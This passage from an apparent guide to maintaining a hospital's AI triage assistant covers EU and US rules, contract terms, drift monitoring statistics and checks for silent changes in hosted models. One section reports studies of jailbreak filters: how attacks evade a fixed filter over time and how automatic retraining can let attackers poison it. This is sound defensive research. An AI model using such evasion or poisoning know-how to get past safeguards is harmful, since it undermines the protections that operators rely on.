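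The support period has to reflect how long people can be expected to use the product. The manufacturer must consider what users reasonably expect, what the product is for and any EU law on its lifetime. It may also consider how long competitors support similar products and how long its own suppliers support the main components. Support must last at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time, as in the Act's example of a contact-tracing app for a pandemic. In that case, support must last only as long as the expected use. Products that people normally keep for more than five years, such as routers and operating systems, need longer support.

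A ten-year message sorter should therefore get about ten years of support. But a manufacturer could argue that nobody should expect to use the sorter for much longer than 14 months, because the model, its main component, lasts only that long. That argument looks weak if the manufacturer plans to replace the model and keep selling the product. It is stronger for a subscription that ends when the model does because, according to the Act's preamble, some software is no longer in use once a subscription expires.

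During the support period, users get free security updates, and each update must remain available for at least ten years or until the period ends, whichever is later. The same rule applies to technical documents, so the manufacturer of a product with fifteen years of support must keep them for fifteen years. The AI Act has no such extension for long-lived systems. The manufacturer must also tell buyers the month and year in which support will end. If it is closing down and can no longer meet its duties, it must warn users and the authorities before it closes.

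According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the Commission adopted in July, the manufacturer must also test its product regularly during the support period. It must review whether new threats call for new tests, and cannot simply repeat the same ones.

These duties leave two gaps for AI. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, so the manufacturer might have to fix a weakness that let outsiders manipulate the message sorter, but not its tendency to underrate children's symptoms. The manufacturer may also stop fixing older versions once it releases a substantially modified one, provided that users can get the new version free and need not pay to adapt their hardware or software. The Act does not mention the cost of testing the new version, which may be the largest cost for a hospital.

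Only some of the Act is in force. The duty to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting began on 11 September 2026, and the EU's reporting platform opened the same day, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The support period and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Products sold before then are exempt from these later duties unless somebody substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty covers them too. The incentive to leave an old product alone is weaker than under the AI Act because, as Orrick notes, modifying an older product does not require bringing all of it up to the new standard.

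Whether a model has a support period at all depends mainly on where it runs and who sells it. Orrick's summary and the text of the Act lead to these results:

| Arrangement | Does the support period apply? |
|---|---|
| The hospital's own system calls a vendor's hosted model | Not to the model |
| A vendor sells a program that the hospital installs and that needs the vendor's own hosted model | Yes, including to the hosted part |
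| A product maker sells such a program, but another company developed and hosts the model | To the program, but not to the model |
| A company sells a program that contains a model and runs on the hospital's computers | Yes |
| A developer gives away an open-source model and makes no money from it | No, though some organisations that maintain such software have lighter duties |
| The product is a medical device under EU law | No, because the Act excludes medical devices |

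The guidance is not binding, and some cases remain arguable. For example, the Act defines software as computer code, and a file containing only model weights may not count as code. But the hospital's hosted model has no statutory support period, and if the hospital's assistant is a medical device, the Act does not apply to the assistant either.

### American rules

The US federal government influences AI as a large customer. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before deployment, monitor them afterwards and stop using any that do not comply. Agencies had a year to apply these practices, including to systems already in use, although officials could grant waivers. Unlike a private European hospital, a federal veterans' hospital therefore could not rely on its system's age to avoid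 such rules.

M-25-22, the memorandum on buying AI, tells agencies to write contracts that let them move their data and models to another supplier, let them test a system regularly while the contract runs, and require the vendor to tell them before it adds new AI features. The memorandum does not bind private hospitals, but they can copy these terms.

Two state laws address catastrophic harm and apply to developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A deployed model that stays the same doesn't require a new report, but large developers must still review their general safety framework every year and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Neither law sets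 a minimum period for supporting a model or keeping it available, so an operator has to secure one by contract.

### What to put in the contract

The hospital needs six terms from its vendor. Anthropic and OpenAI offer everyone parts of some of these terms on their public pages about models and retirements. Large customers may be able to negotiate more.

| Term | What the hospital should ask for | What Anthropic and OpenAI publish |
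|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed availability date | A date before which the vendor may not retire the model, with compensation if it does | Retirement dates for models they are withdrawing; Anthropic also gives tentative earliest dates for newer ones |
| Notice of changes | Written warning of changes to the model, its settings and its filters, long enough for a full retest | Advance notice of retirements |
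| Fixed snapshot | The right to keep using the exact version that passed the test | Dated snapshots of many models |
| Test access to successors | A period in which the old and new models are both available | Recommended replacements, but no guaranteed overlap for testing |
| Escrow | An independent company that holds a copy of the model and releases it if the vendor fails | Nothing in their retirement policies |
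| Exit help | Export of logs and fine-tuning data, and practical help with moving to another vendor | Advice on moving to their own newer models |

The fixed snapshot is the easiest to get, because the hospital only has to avoid using an alias, a name that the vendor can point to a different version. But the vendor can still change the service around a fixed model, as Anthropic did when it removed the temperature setting. The notice clause should therefore cover any change on the vendor's side that could affect a test result.

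The availability date is worth the most. Anthropic's tentative date for Claude Fable 5.2 is eleven months away, so a hospital that needed three months for testing could expect only eight months of service, with no guarantee. If the vendor instead promised to keep each model available for 21 months from release, the hospital would get 18 months of service from each and need six replacements in ten years, compared with ten if each model gave it 11 months of service. A vendor has good reason to resist, because it would have to reserve computing capacity for an old model that few other customers still wanted. The hospital should expect to pay for the promise, and it can compare the price with the cost of the four retests it would avoid.

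If the hospital buys the system through a product maker, the product maker's promises depend on its own contract with the vendor. A product maker that guarantees ten years of service, but is assured of its current model for only eleven months, is promising to replace the model many times. The hospital's contract should state who tests each replacement, who pays and whether the hospital may refuse a version that fails.

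Escrow is common for ordinary business software but much harder to arrange for a leading hosted model. The weights are among the vendor's most valuable secrets, and a hospital that received them would also need the serving software, suitable computers and staff to run it all. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but the commitment gives customers no right to use them and no protection if the company fails. Escrow is more realistic for the product maker's part of the system, such as its prompts, filters and test sets. For the model itself, the hospital could keep an open-weight substitute tested and ready, at its own expense.

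## Detecting changes in the conditions of use

A contract can require a vendor to announce changes to its model, but nobody will tell the hospital when its patients start to write different messages. The hospital has to learn that from the messages, the assistant's mistakes or the nurses who work with the assistant. Different kinds of drift show up in different ways, and a monitor that detects one kind well can miss another.

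### Three kinds of drift

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard statistical definitions. Here x is an input, such as a patient's message, and y is the right answer, such as "urgent" or "routine".

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, p(x), while the right answer to any given input stays the same. When the hospital opens its children's clinic, more messages come from parents, but a message about a feverish baby is as urgent as it always was.
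- **Label shift** is a change in how common each answer is, p(y), while the messages within each class look the same as before. Suppose flu season raises the urgent share from 5% to 10% of 3,000 weekly messages. An assistant that misses 1% of urgent messages still misses 1%, but that now means three patients a week instead of one or two.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the right answer to the same input, p(y|x). If new guidance tells doctors to treat mild fever as urgent in patients who take a certain medicine, yesterday's routine message is urgent today, word for word.

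Real events often mix these. Dolin and colleagues also limit their proposals to predictive models, excluding language models that write text. The definitions still fit the message sorter, because it gives one of two answers and a doctor can say which is right. They would be a much poorer fit for an assistant that writes replies to patients.

### Comparing inputs

The cheapest monitors compare recent inputs with those in the original test, and nobody has to work out the right answers. For a single quantity, such as the patient's age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

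**D = max |F_test(x) − F_now(x)|**

Here F(x) is the share of messages from patients aged x or younger. If the share from children rises from 5% to 30%, D is at least 0.25. With 5,000 messages from the test and 3,000 from the past week, D would exceed about 0.03 by chance only one time in twenty, so the hospital would notice the new clinic within a week.

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation, caught a subtler change this way. It uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients will need a hospital stay, so that nurses can contact them beforehand. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit's input monitor raised an alarm in mid-2023 about the results of one blood test. Investigators traced the change to a new testing kit that the laboratories had adopted in March. The change was real but had little effect on the predictions. A later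 simulation found that after 18 months the new kit would have moved the predicted risk by more than one percentage point for only about 1% of patients.

Comparing inputs can't generally show whether a shift is harmful. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* points out that a large shift can be harmless or harmful depending on where it falls relative to the model's decision boundary. With thousands of messages a week, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so the hospital should base its alarm on the size of the difference as well as its significance. Input monitors also miss pure concept drift, in which the correct outputs change but the inputs don't.

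To detect changes in free text or in many quantities at once, engineers can use maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two whole sets of data points. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, applied it to the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted which patients would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor compared the model's outputs in a moving 14-day window with its earlier outputs, and did not require records of who had died.

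The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It also flagged a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, although a comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier data had shown none. Averaging over a long period can hide a brief change. The monitor detected nothing when two hospitals upgraded a third blood test.

Some of the detected changes substantially worsened the model's performance. After one of the changes in blood testing, its AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers ran the whole study on past data, and no doctor was relying on the monitor.

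Another way to check a model without knowing the right answers is to compare its outputs with those of other models. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes an ensemble of models that checks a commercial brain haemorrhage detector scan by scan, without access to the detector's internals. The hospital could similarly sort the same messages with a second model and count the disagreements. This would not catch mistakes that both models make, and two language models trained on similar text probably share quite a few.

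### Counting mistakes

To find out whether the assistant is getting worse, somebody has to establish the right answers. In the hospital's case, doctors read a random sample of messages and label each one urgent or routine. The question is then how many labelled urgent messages the hospital needs before it can tell a real rise in the miss rate from bad luck. If p₀ is the old miss rate and p₁ the new one, the usual approximation is:

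**n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²**

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real rise. For example, a hospital's assistant might normally miss 2% of urgent messages but have begun to miss 4%. The numerator is then about 0.395. Dividing it by 0.02, the difference between the two rates, and squaring the result gives about 390 labelled urgent messages. The hospital would expect 8 misses among them at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13.

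| Rise in the miss rate | Labelled urgent messages needed | Time at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | about 120 | 6 weeks |
| 2% to 4% | about 390 | 20 weeks |
| 0.7% to 1.6% (the children's clinic) | about 740 | 37 weeks |
| 2% to 3% | about 1,400 | 70 weeks |

Even 20 urgent messages a week is a lot of work, because if one message in 20 is urgent, doctors have to read 400 random messages to find them. A hospital with 150 urgent messages a week would miss about 120 of them over the 20 weeks, twice as many as before. In the case of the children's clinic, input monitoring would reveal the change in the first week through a count of children's messages, while the error count would take most of a year.

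A fixed sample also has to be complete before anyone looks at the result. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, updates after every labelled message instead. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several studies that have applied such charts to clinical AI. The rule is:

**S_new = max(0, S_old + w)**

To detect a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 4%, the hospital sets w to +0.69 for every missed urgent message and −0.02 for every one the assistant marked correctly. These are the natural logarithms of 0.04/0.02 and 0.96/0.98, which measure how strongly each result supports the higher rate over the lower one. At a 2% miss rate, the sum keeps falling back to zero, and at 4% it tends to climb. The hospital investigates when the sum passes a set limit.

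With the limit at about 3.8, false alarms would be about as rare as with the fixed test, roughly one in 7,800 labelled messages. Detecting a rise to 4% would then take about 380 labelled messages on average, so the shortage of labels would still be a problem. The chart helps most with sudden failures. If the miss rate jumped to 10%, it would raise an alarm after about 80 messages, or four weeks. It is least useful for small, lasting rises. When the miss rate is below about 2.9%, the sum still tends to fall, so the hospital's miss rate could stay at 2.8% for years without an alarm.

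All these calculations use one miss rate for everybody. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that a system's overall accuracy can look stable while it fails a particular group of patients. Splitting the sample by group reveals such failures but makes each sample smaller. If children send 30% of the urgent messages, 20 labelled messages a week include only six from children.

### Indicators tied to the safety case

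A hospital could monitor dozens of quantities and still not know which of them matter to its argument for safety. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, address this by linking measurements to the claims, assumptions and safeguards in a safety case. They define a safety performance indicator by a metric, a threshold and an exposure, meaning the amount of use over which to measure:

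**metric ≤ threshold, over a stated exposure**

Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway while taxiing. The indicator for the worst outcome is at most one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. If a tenth of operations take place in particular conditions, such as dusk on a wet runway, the matching indicator is at most one departure in 100,000 of those operations.

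By the rule of three from the section on validity periods, showing an accident rate below one in a million would take three million operations without an accident. At 500 operations a day, that is more than 16 years, which is too long to wait to find out whether the system is safe. Denney and Pai therefore divide the overall target among the safeguards, such as emergency braking and a way to disengage the neural network when it fails. Safeguards fail more often than aircraft leave runways, so their indicators provide evidence about the system's safety sooner.

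For the message sorter, three indicators might look like this:

| Claim or assumption | Metric | Threshold | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses no more than 1% of urgent messages | Misses in the labelled sample | 4 | 300 labelled urgent messages |
| The filter sends every mention of chest pain to a nurse | Chest-pain messages among those marked routine | 0 | 3,000 messages |
| Nurses reread a sample every evening | Evenings missed | 2 | One month |

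Denney and Pai are particularly concerned about "practical drift", in which people gradually relax safeguards to get more work done. Because no accident follows, the relaxed practice comes to seem normal, and the system runs at a higher risk than anyone approved. At the hospital, nurses might cut their evening sample from 100 messages to 60 and then to 20. The indicator in the last row would miss this because it counts evenings, not messages. Indicators, like triggers for re-validation, cover only the changes that somebody anticipated.

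### What happened in hospitals

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts from its sepsis model. The model, made by the medical-records company Epic, alerted staff to patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had complained of too many alerts.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. Between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

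The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so those figures don't show that it had declined. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. But staff who get 43% more alerts during a pandemic have a problem even if every alert is right. Nurses noticed the problem, and an operator should make it easy for staff to report such problems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends that senior clinicians and safety teams also look for clusters of cases in which staff overrule the AI, for near misses and for changes in how long people take to deal with its output.

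Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. The range matters more to a buyer than the average, because a hospital cannot tell in advance where in the range it will fall. The new version still produced many false alarms.

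*A global log for medical AI* describes one of the largest recent records of a model in use, covering 2.9 million predictions over eight months. The model predicts which patients will miss their appointments at Mount Sinai, a New York health system. During heat waves, storms and floods, patients missed more appointments and the model's AUROC, already a modest 0.646, fell by up to 0.084. The model also did badly on evening appointments, predicting that patients would miss 32% of them when they actually missed 59%. Evening appointments were only 0.07% of the total, so the overall figures did not reveal this failure. Evening clinics had a very different mix of patients, with far more appointments in women's health.

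A model's performance can also decline gradually. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have at its original performance. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study across many fields that found deterioration in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, but cautions that this does not mean 91% of medical AI products will get worse.

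Moving a product to a new site can have a similar effect to the passage of time. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of approved products that look for blood clots in the lungs. In the developers' own validation, the products found 91% of clots and correctly cleared 94% of patients without one. Elsewhere, the figures were 89% and 88%. The drop from 94% to 88% means that false alarms doubled, from 6% to 12% of patients without a clot.

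Most operators are not set up to notice such changes. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies on putting responsible-AI principles into practice and found that many propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic use. They also note that a model's performance can fall while ordinary system measures, such as processor and memory use, stay normal.

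Shared registries could help hospitals that are too small to collect enough labels. In its *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), the American College of Radiology told practices to monitor their AI for drift and to define rules for stopping it. The college also runs a registry called Assess-AI, which covers 12 uses, including brain haemorrhage and collapsed lung. A language model extracts the finding from each radiologist's report, and the registry compares that finding with the AI's output. Each hospital can then see how often the two agree and how its rate compares with similar hospitals' rates and the national figure.

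The comparison can also help identify the cause of a change. If agreement between radiologists and the AI falls at one hospital but holds steady at others using the same product, the cause is probably local, such as a new scanner. If it falls everywhere in the same month, the cause is more likely the vendor's software. However, the radiologist and the AI can both miss the same clot, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

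### When the system changes the data used to judge it

Suppose the assistant correctly marks a message as urgent, a nurse calls the patient, and early treatment keeps him out of intensive care. If the hospital judges the assistant by whether "urgent" patients ended up in intensive care, this success counts as a false alarm. Retraining on such records would teach the model that patients like him don't need urgent care.

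Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and researchers often use those same orders to decide afterwards who had sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* acknowledges this problem in its data from two county emergency departments, where the alert was live throughout. The model still performed poorly there, but how it would have performed without the alerts is unknown.

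Doctors' suspicions can also affect a model's inputs. Much of the Epic model's apparent skill came from information that existed because a doctor was already worried. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's reported success rate of 87% fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

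*A global log for medical AI* describes a way to measure the effect. At the University Hospital of Bern, a model warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. In three months of logs, doctors ordered more laboratory tests after its alerts, and the model takes laboratory results as inputs. The Bern researchers are running a randomised trial in which the units have periods with alerts and periods without, so they can compare the two. A hospital that switches its system on without such a trial cannot make this comparison.

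An operator without a trial can still protect some of its data from the AI's influence. For the message sorter, doctors should label a random sample of messages, including some marked routine, without seeing how the sorter classified them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes a similar audit for British hospitals that might let AI report normal X-rays alone. With no radiologist reading those images, a hospital could no longer make the usual comparisons between readers, so it would have to send a random selection of "normal" X-rays to a radiologist. Assess-AI has a milder version of the same problem, because a radiologist who has seen the AI's result may be more inclined to agree with it.

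### People who adapt on purpose

Patients may learn that any message containing the words "chest pain" goes straight to a nurse. Some patients with a sore knee will then mention chest pain too, and nurses will take longer to reach real emergencies. These patients mean no harm, but they are adapting to the system, and they will adapt again if the hospital changes the rule.

Attackers do this much more persistently. Many operators screen requests with a misuse filter, a separate and usually small model that tries to block attempts to get harmful material from the main model. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how well such a filter works over time, using 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a filter on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose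 from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Regular retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. With the filters set to block only one harmless request in a thousand, the fixed filter missed about 4% of attacks over the period, while one retrained weekly missed 0.3%. Surprisingly, retraining worked as well when each week's filter labelled the next week's data as when people labelled it.

This worked because the attacks changed slowly and the filter started from a full month of human labels. When the filter started from only one week of human labels and was retrained monthly, it missed 4.4% of attacks at a slightly looser setting, compared with 4.5% without retraining. Against two types of attack absent from the training data, even the filter retrained weekly caught only 10% and 14% of the attempts that produced harmful answers. The study also assumed that attackers were not deliberately working around the filter,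 which is optimistic for a product in public use.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures for a commercial filter. It describes a system at the Chinese security company Sangfor that generates new training examples whenever staff confirm that the filter has a gap. Retraining cut the share of harmful requests that the filter missed in one new category from 57% to 1%, and the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocked in another from 67% to 2%. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 gaps without further human help, and the six rounds that the paper describes in detail took 16 to 24 hours each. Some of the authors work for Sangfor, so the results deserve some caution, but the large gains fit with what Piet and colleagues found.

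The same paper gives another example of the limits of input monitoring. A rival method retrains its filter whenever requests look statistically unusual, but it never retrained for two of the new harm categories because those requests looked like ordinary text. Sangfor learns of many such gaps from its customers.

Automatic retraining also lets attackers who can influence the training data weaken the filter. Sangfor keeps a human check at the start of each round partly for this reason. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a stricter system, in which new attacks or shifts in the data start an investigation but never change the live filter automatically. The component that proposes a change cannot approve it or edit the labels used to test it.

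### Responding to an alarm

When an alarm alerts the hospital to a change, the right response depends on the cause. Suppose the assistant starts marking twice as many messages as urgent. That could be correct during a flu epidemic, but it is an error if the cause is a new messaging app that adds alarming headings to every message. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites research showing that when people mistake a change in the inputs for a change in how common a disease is, adjusting the model accordingly can make its risk estimates less accurate.

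The hospital should investigate first, starting with quick checks: whether anyone has edited the prompt, whether the vendor has changed the model without saying so, and whether a clinic has opened or the laboratory has bought new equipment. Meanwhile, doctors can label an extra batch of recent messages, concentrating on the group that seems to be affected.

If patients could come to harm during the investigation, the hospital can narrow the assistant's use. For the children's clinic, it could send all children's messages directly to nurses, leaving the assistant to sort only adults' messages. The assistant misses 0.5% of urgent messages from adults, so the claim that it misses at most 1% would be true again the same day. If children send 30% of all messages, nurses would have to read about 900 more a week. Narrowing works only when the hospital knows which messages are causing the trouble,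 which is another reason to record results by group.

Retraining takes longer and carries its own risks. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats it as an option after an investigation into the cause, not as an automatic response to every shift. A model trained heavily on recent cases can lose accuracy on older ones. In the Toronto study, Subasri and colleagues found that longer training on new data caused this kind of forgetting, although updating the model when the monitor detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. They also report that updating raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model alone. The direction of this result is more credible than its size. A gain that large is hard to believe because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or lower, which is close to guessing.

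An operator of a hosted model may be unable to retrain it. A hospital in that position would have to change its prompt or filter, or switch to another model, and test the result before using it.

The last option is to stop using the system. Michigan's decision to pause its sepsis alerts was relatively easy because nurses and doctors were still watching for sepsis themselves. The same decision is harder for a hospital whose nurses have not sorted messages for three years. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends defining "failure" before a system goes into use and planning how to remove it safely. Where nobody can monitor a system properly, the paper suggests licensing it only for a short period, after which it must pass its tests again.

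The hospital might decide, for example, that nurses go back to reading every message if the cumulative sum passes twice its limit, or if a patient comes to serious harm after a message is wrongly marked "routine". It also has to give somebody the authority to make that decision, because an alarm at two in the morning is of little use if the nurse on duty has to wait for a committee before she can switch the assistant off. Interviews with people who work on healthcare AI gave *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* its title.

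## Checking that the running system is the one that was tested

When the hospital's assistant starts missing urgent messages more often, either the messages or the assistant may have changed. Changes to a hosted model are hard to check for because the hospital sees only the model's name and its answers. The vendor can change a good deal of the system under the same name, and if it doesn't tell the hospital, the hospital keeps relying on test results for a system that is no longer running.

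### How a system changes under the same name

Vendors use aliases to move customers to a new version without asking them to change anything. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users under the old name. An operator can ask for a snapshot instead, but even a name that looks fixed can be redirected to another model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. Together AI listed the change in its public changelog, but customers who didn't read the changelog could have missed it.

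Many vendors also put their own instructions before the user's text, and can edit them without changing the model. In 2025, altered instructions reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X three times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok's makers blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

A host can compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which reduces the memory it needs. The same model name can therefore refer to different sets of weights. According to Ali (2026) on the chip maker AMD's blog, GLM-5.3-Flash comes in versions with 306 GB and 173 GB of weights. Compression can be harmless, but users may not notice when it isn't. The hosting company Umans AI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 for four days. Users called its speed intoxicating, but the company withdrew it because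 it judged the output not useful enough.

The hospital's own part of the system can also change without anyone noticing. If the pharmacy's software supplier renames a field in the medicines list, the model may start receiving a blank where it used to receive the name of a patient's blood thinner.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

Faults in the serving software are especially hard to catch because the vendor may not know about them either. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had gotten worse. The company eventually found three overlapping faults, none of them in the models' weights.

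| Fault | What went wrong | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Requests went to servers set up for a coming version that accepted much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting made very unlikely words probable, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and errors into code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
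| Lost words | A compiler error sometimes removed the most probable next word from the choices | Haiku 3.5, 26 August to 5 September; probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The first fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages sent there too. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. The peak was 0.18% of requests through Amazon's cloud service and below 0.0004% through Google's. Two hospitals using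 the same snapshot in the same week could therefore have had very different exposure to the fault, depending on which service they used.

The third fault was in how Anthropic's software selected words. To choose each word, the model calculates a probability for every candidate and keeps only the most likely ones. The software found these with a fast, approximate method that occasionally returned completely wrong results. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for another problem also hid this fault, until they removed it in August 2025 believing that they had fixed the cause of the original problem. The fault then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether a debugging tool was running. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and advised users that they might need to retune a sampling setting. An operator that had tested its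 system in July would have had to consider the effects of both the fault and the repair.

Anthropic's routine evaluations missed all this for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answers still scored well. The company didn't run quality tests continuously on the servers customers were using, where the misrouting happened. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

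Anthropic published the affected models and dates in *Model output quality* (2025) on 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began. It has since promised more sensitive evaluations that run continuously on its live servers.

### Later cases

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints, in spring 2026, to three product changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code and told users. On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug kept clearing it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude write worse code.

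The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. The instruction had gone through weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop appeared on one evaluation only after Anthropic ran a broader set. These changes affected Claude Code users, even though the model names stayed the same, but did not affect customers who called the models directly.

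Stella Laurenzo, a user, could document the change because she had kept her records. She analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but that the symptoms match closely.

OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming assistant, in October 2025. Its report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), identifies no single large cause. The team found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and that a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team missed a fault in a release of 1 October. According to Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the fault gave programs started by Codex different settings from those in the user's own session, with no obvious error message.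 Fitch, an outsider, reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release.

Some faults appear only when a service is busy. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes how the Chinese developer of GLM-5 could not reproduce the garbled text users had reported until it simulated heavy load. Even then, only three to five requests in 10,000 went wrong.

In most of these cases, users noticed first. The hospital can't count on that because, while a programmer sees bad code within minutes, a patient whose message is marked routine doesn't know how the assistant classified it.

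### Testing a hosted model from outside

An operator can look for silent changes without the vendor's help. The basic method has five steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and keep it private.
2. On the day the system passes its safety test, send each prompt many times and save every answer. This is the reference sample.
3. Send the same prompts later, with the same settings.
4. Calculate a single number for how much the new answers differ from the reference sample.
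5. Work out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

Each prompt has to be sent many times because a model can answer it differently each time. Suppose the hospital includes a borderline message, which the assistant answers with "urgent" 30 times out of 50 in the reference sample and 15 times out of 50 a month later. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the hospital's computer runs a permutation test. It mixes all 100 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 50 and records the difference in the number of "urgent" answers, then repeats this thousands of times. A difference of 15 or more appears in only about one shuffle in 200, so chance is a poor explanation. A message about crushing chest pain would be much less useful, because both the old model and the new one would probably answer "urgent" every time.

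In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a test of this kind, comparing whole passages of text, to audit services offering Meta's Llama models. They found that 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. But running such checks continuously was expensive. DailyBench, a project that put five models through a standard set of questions four times a day, cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

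Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made monitoring far cheaper by using the probabilities behind each word. Some services return the logarithm of the probability for each of the likeliest next tokens (words or parts of words). The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records these values. It repeats the request several times because the values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed. For each token i, it averages the old values and the new ones, and then calculates:

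**S = (1/n) × Σ |average_old(i) − average_new(i)|**

Here n is the number of different tokens seen. A permutation test shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. One letter is enough because most changes to a model, such as further training or compression, alter weights throughout it and so slightly affect its response to almost any input.

The researchers tested the method on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small open-weight models. Here, AUROC measures how well a method distinguishes altered models from unaltered ones.

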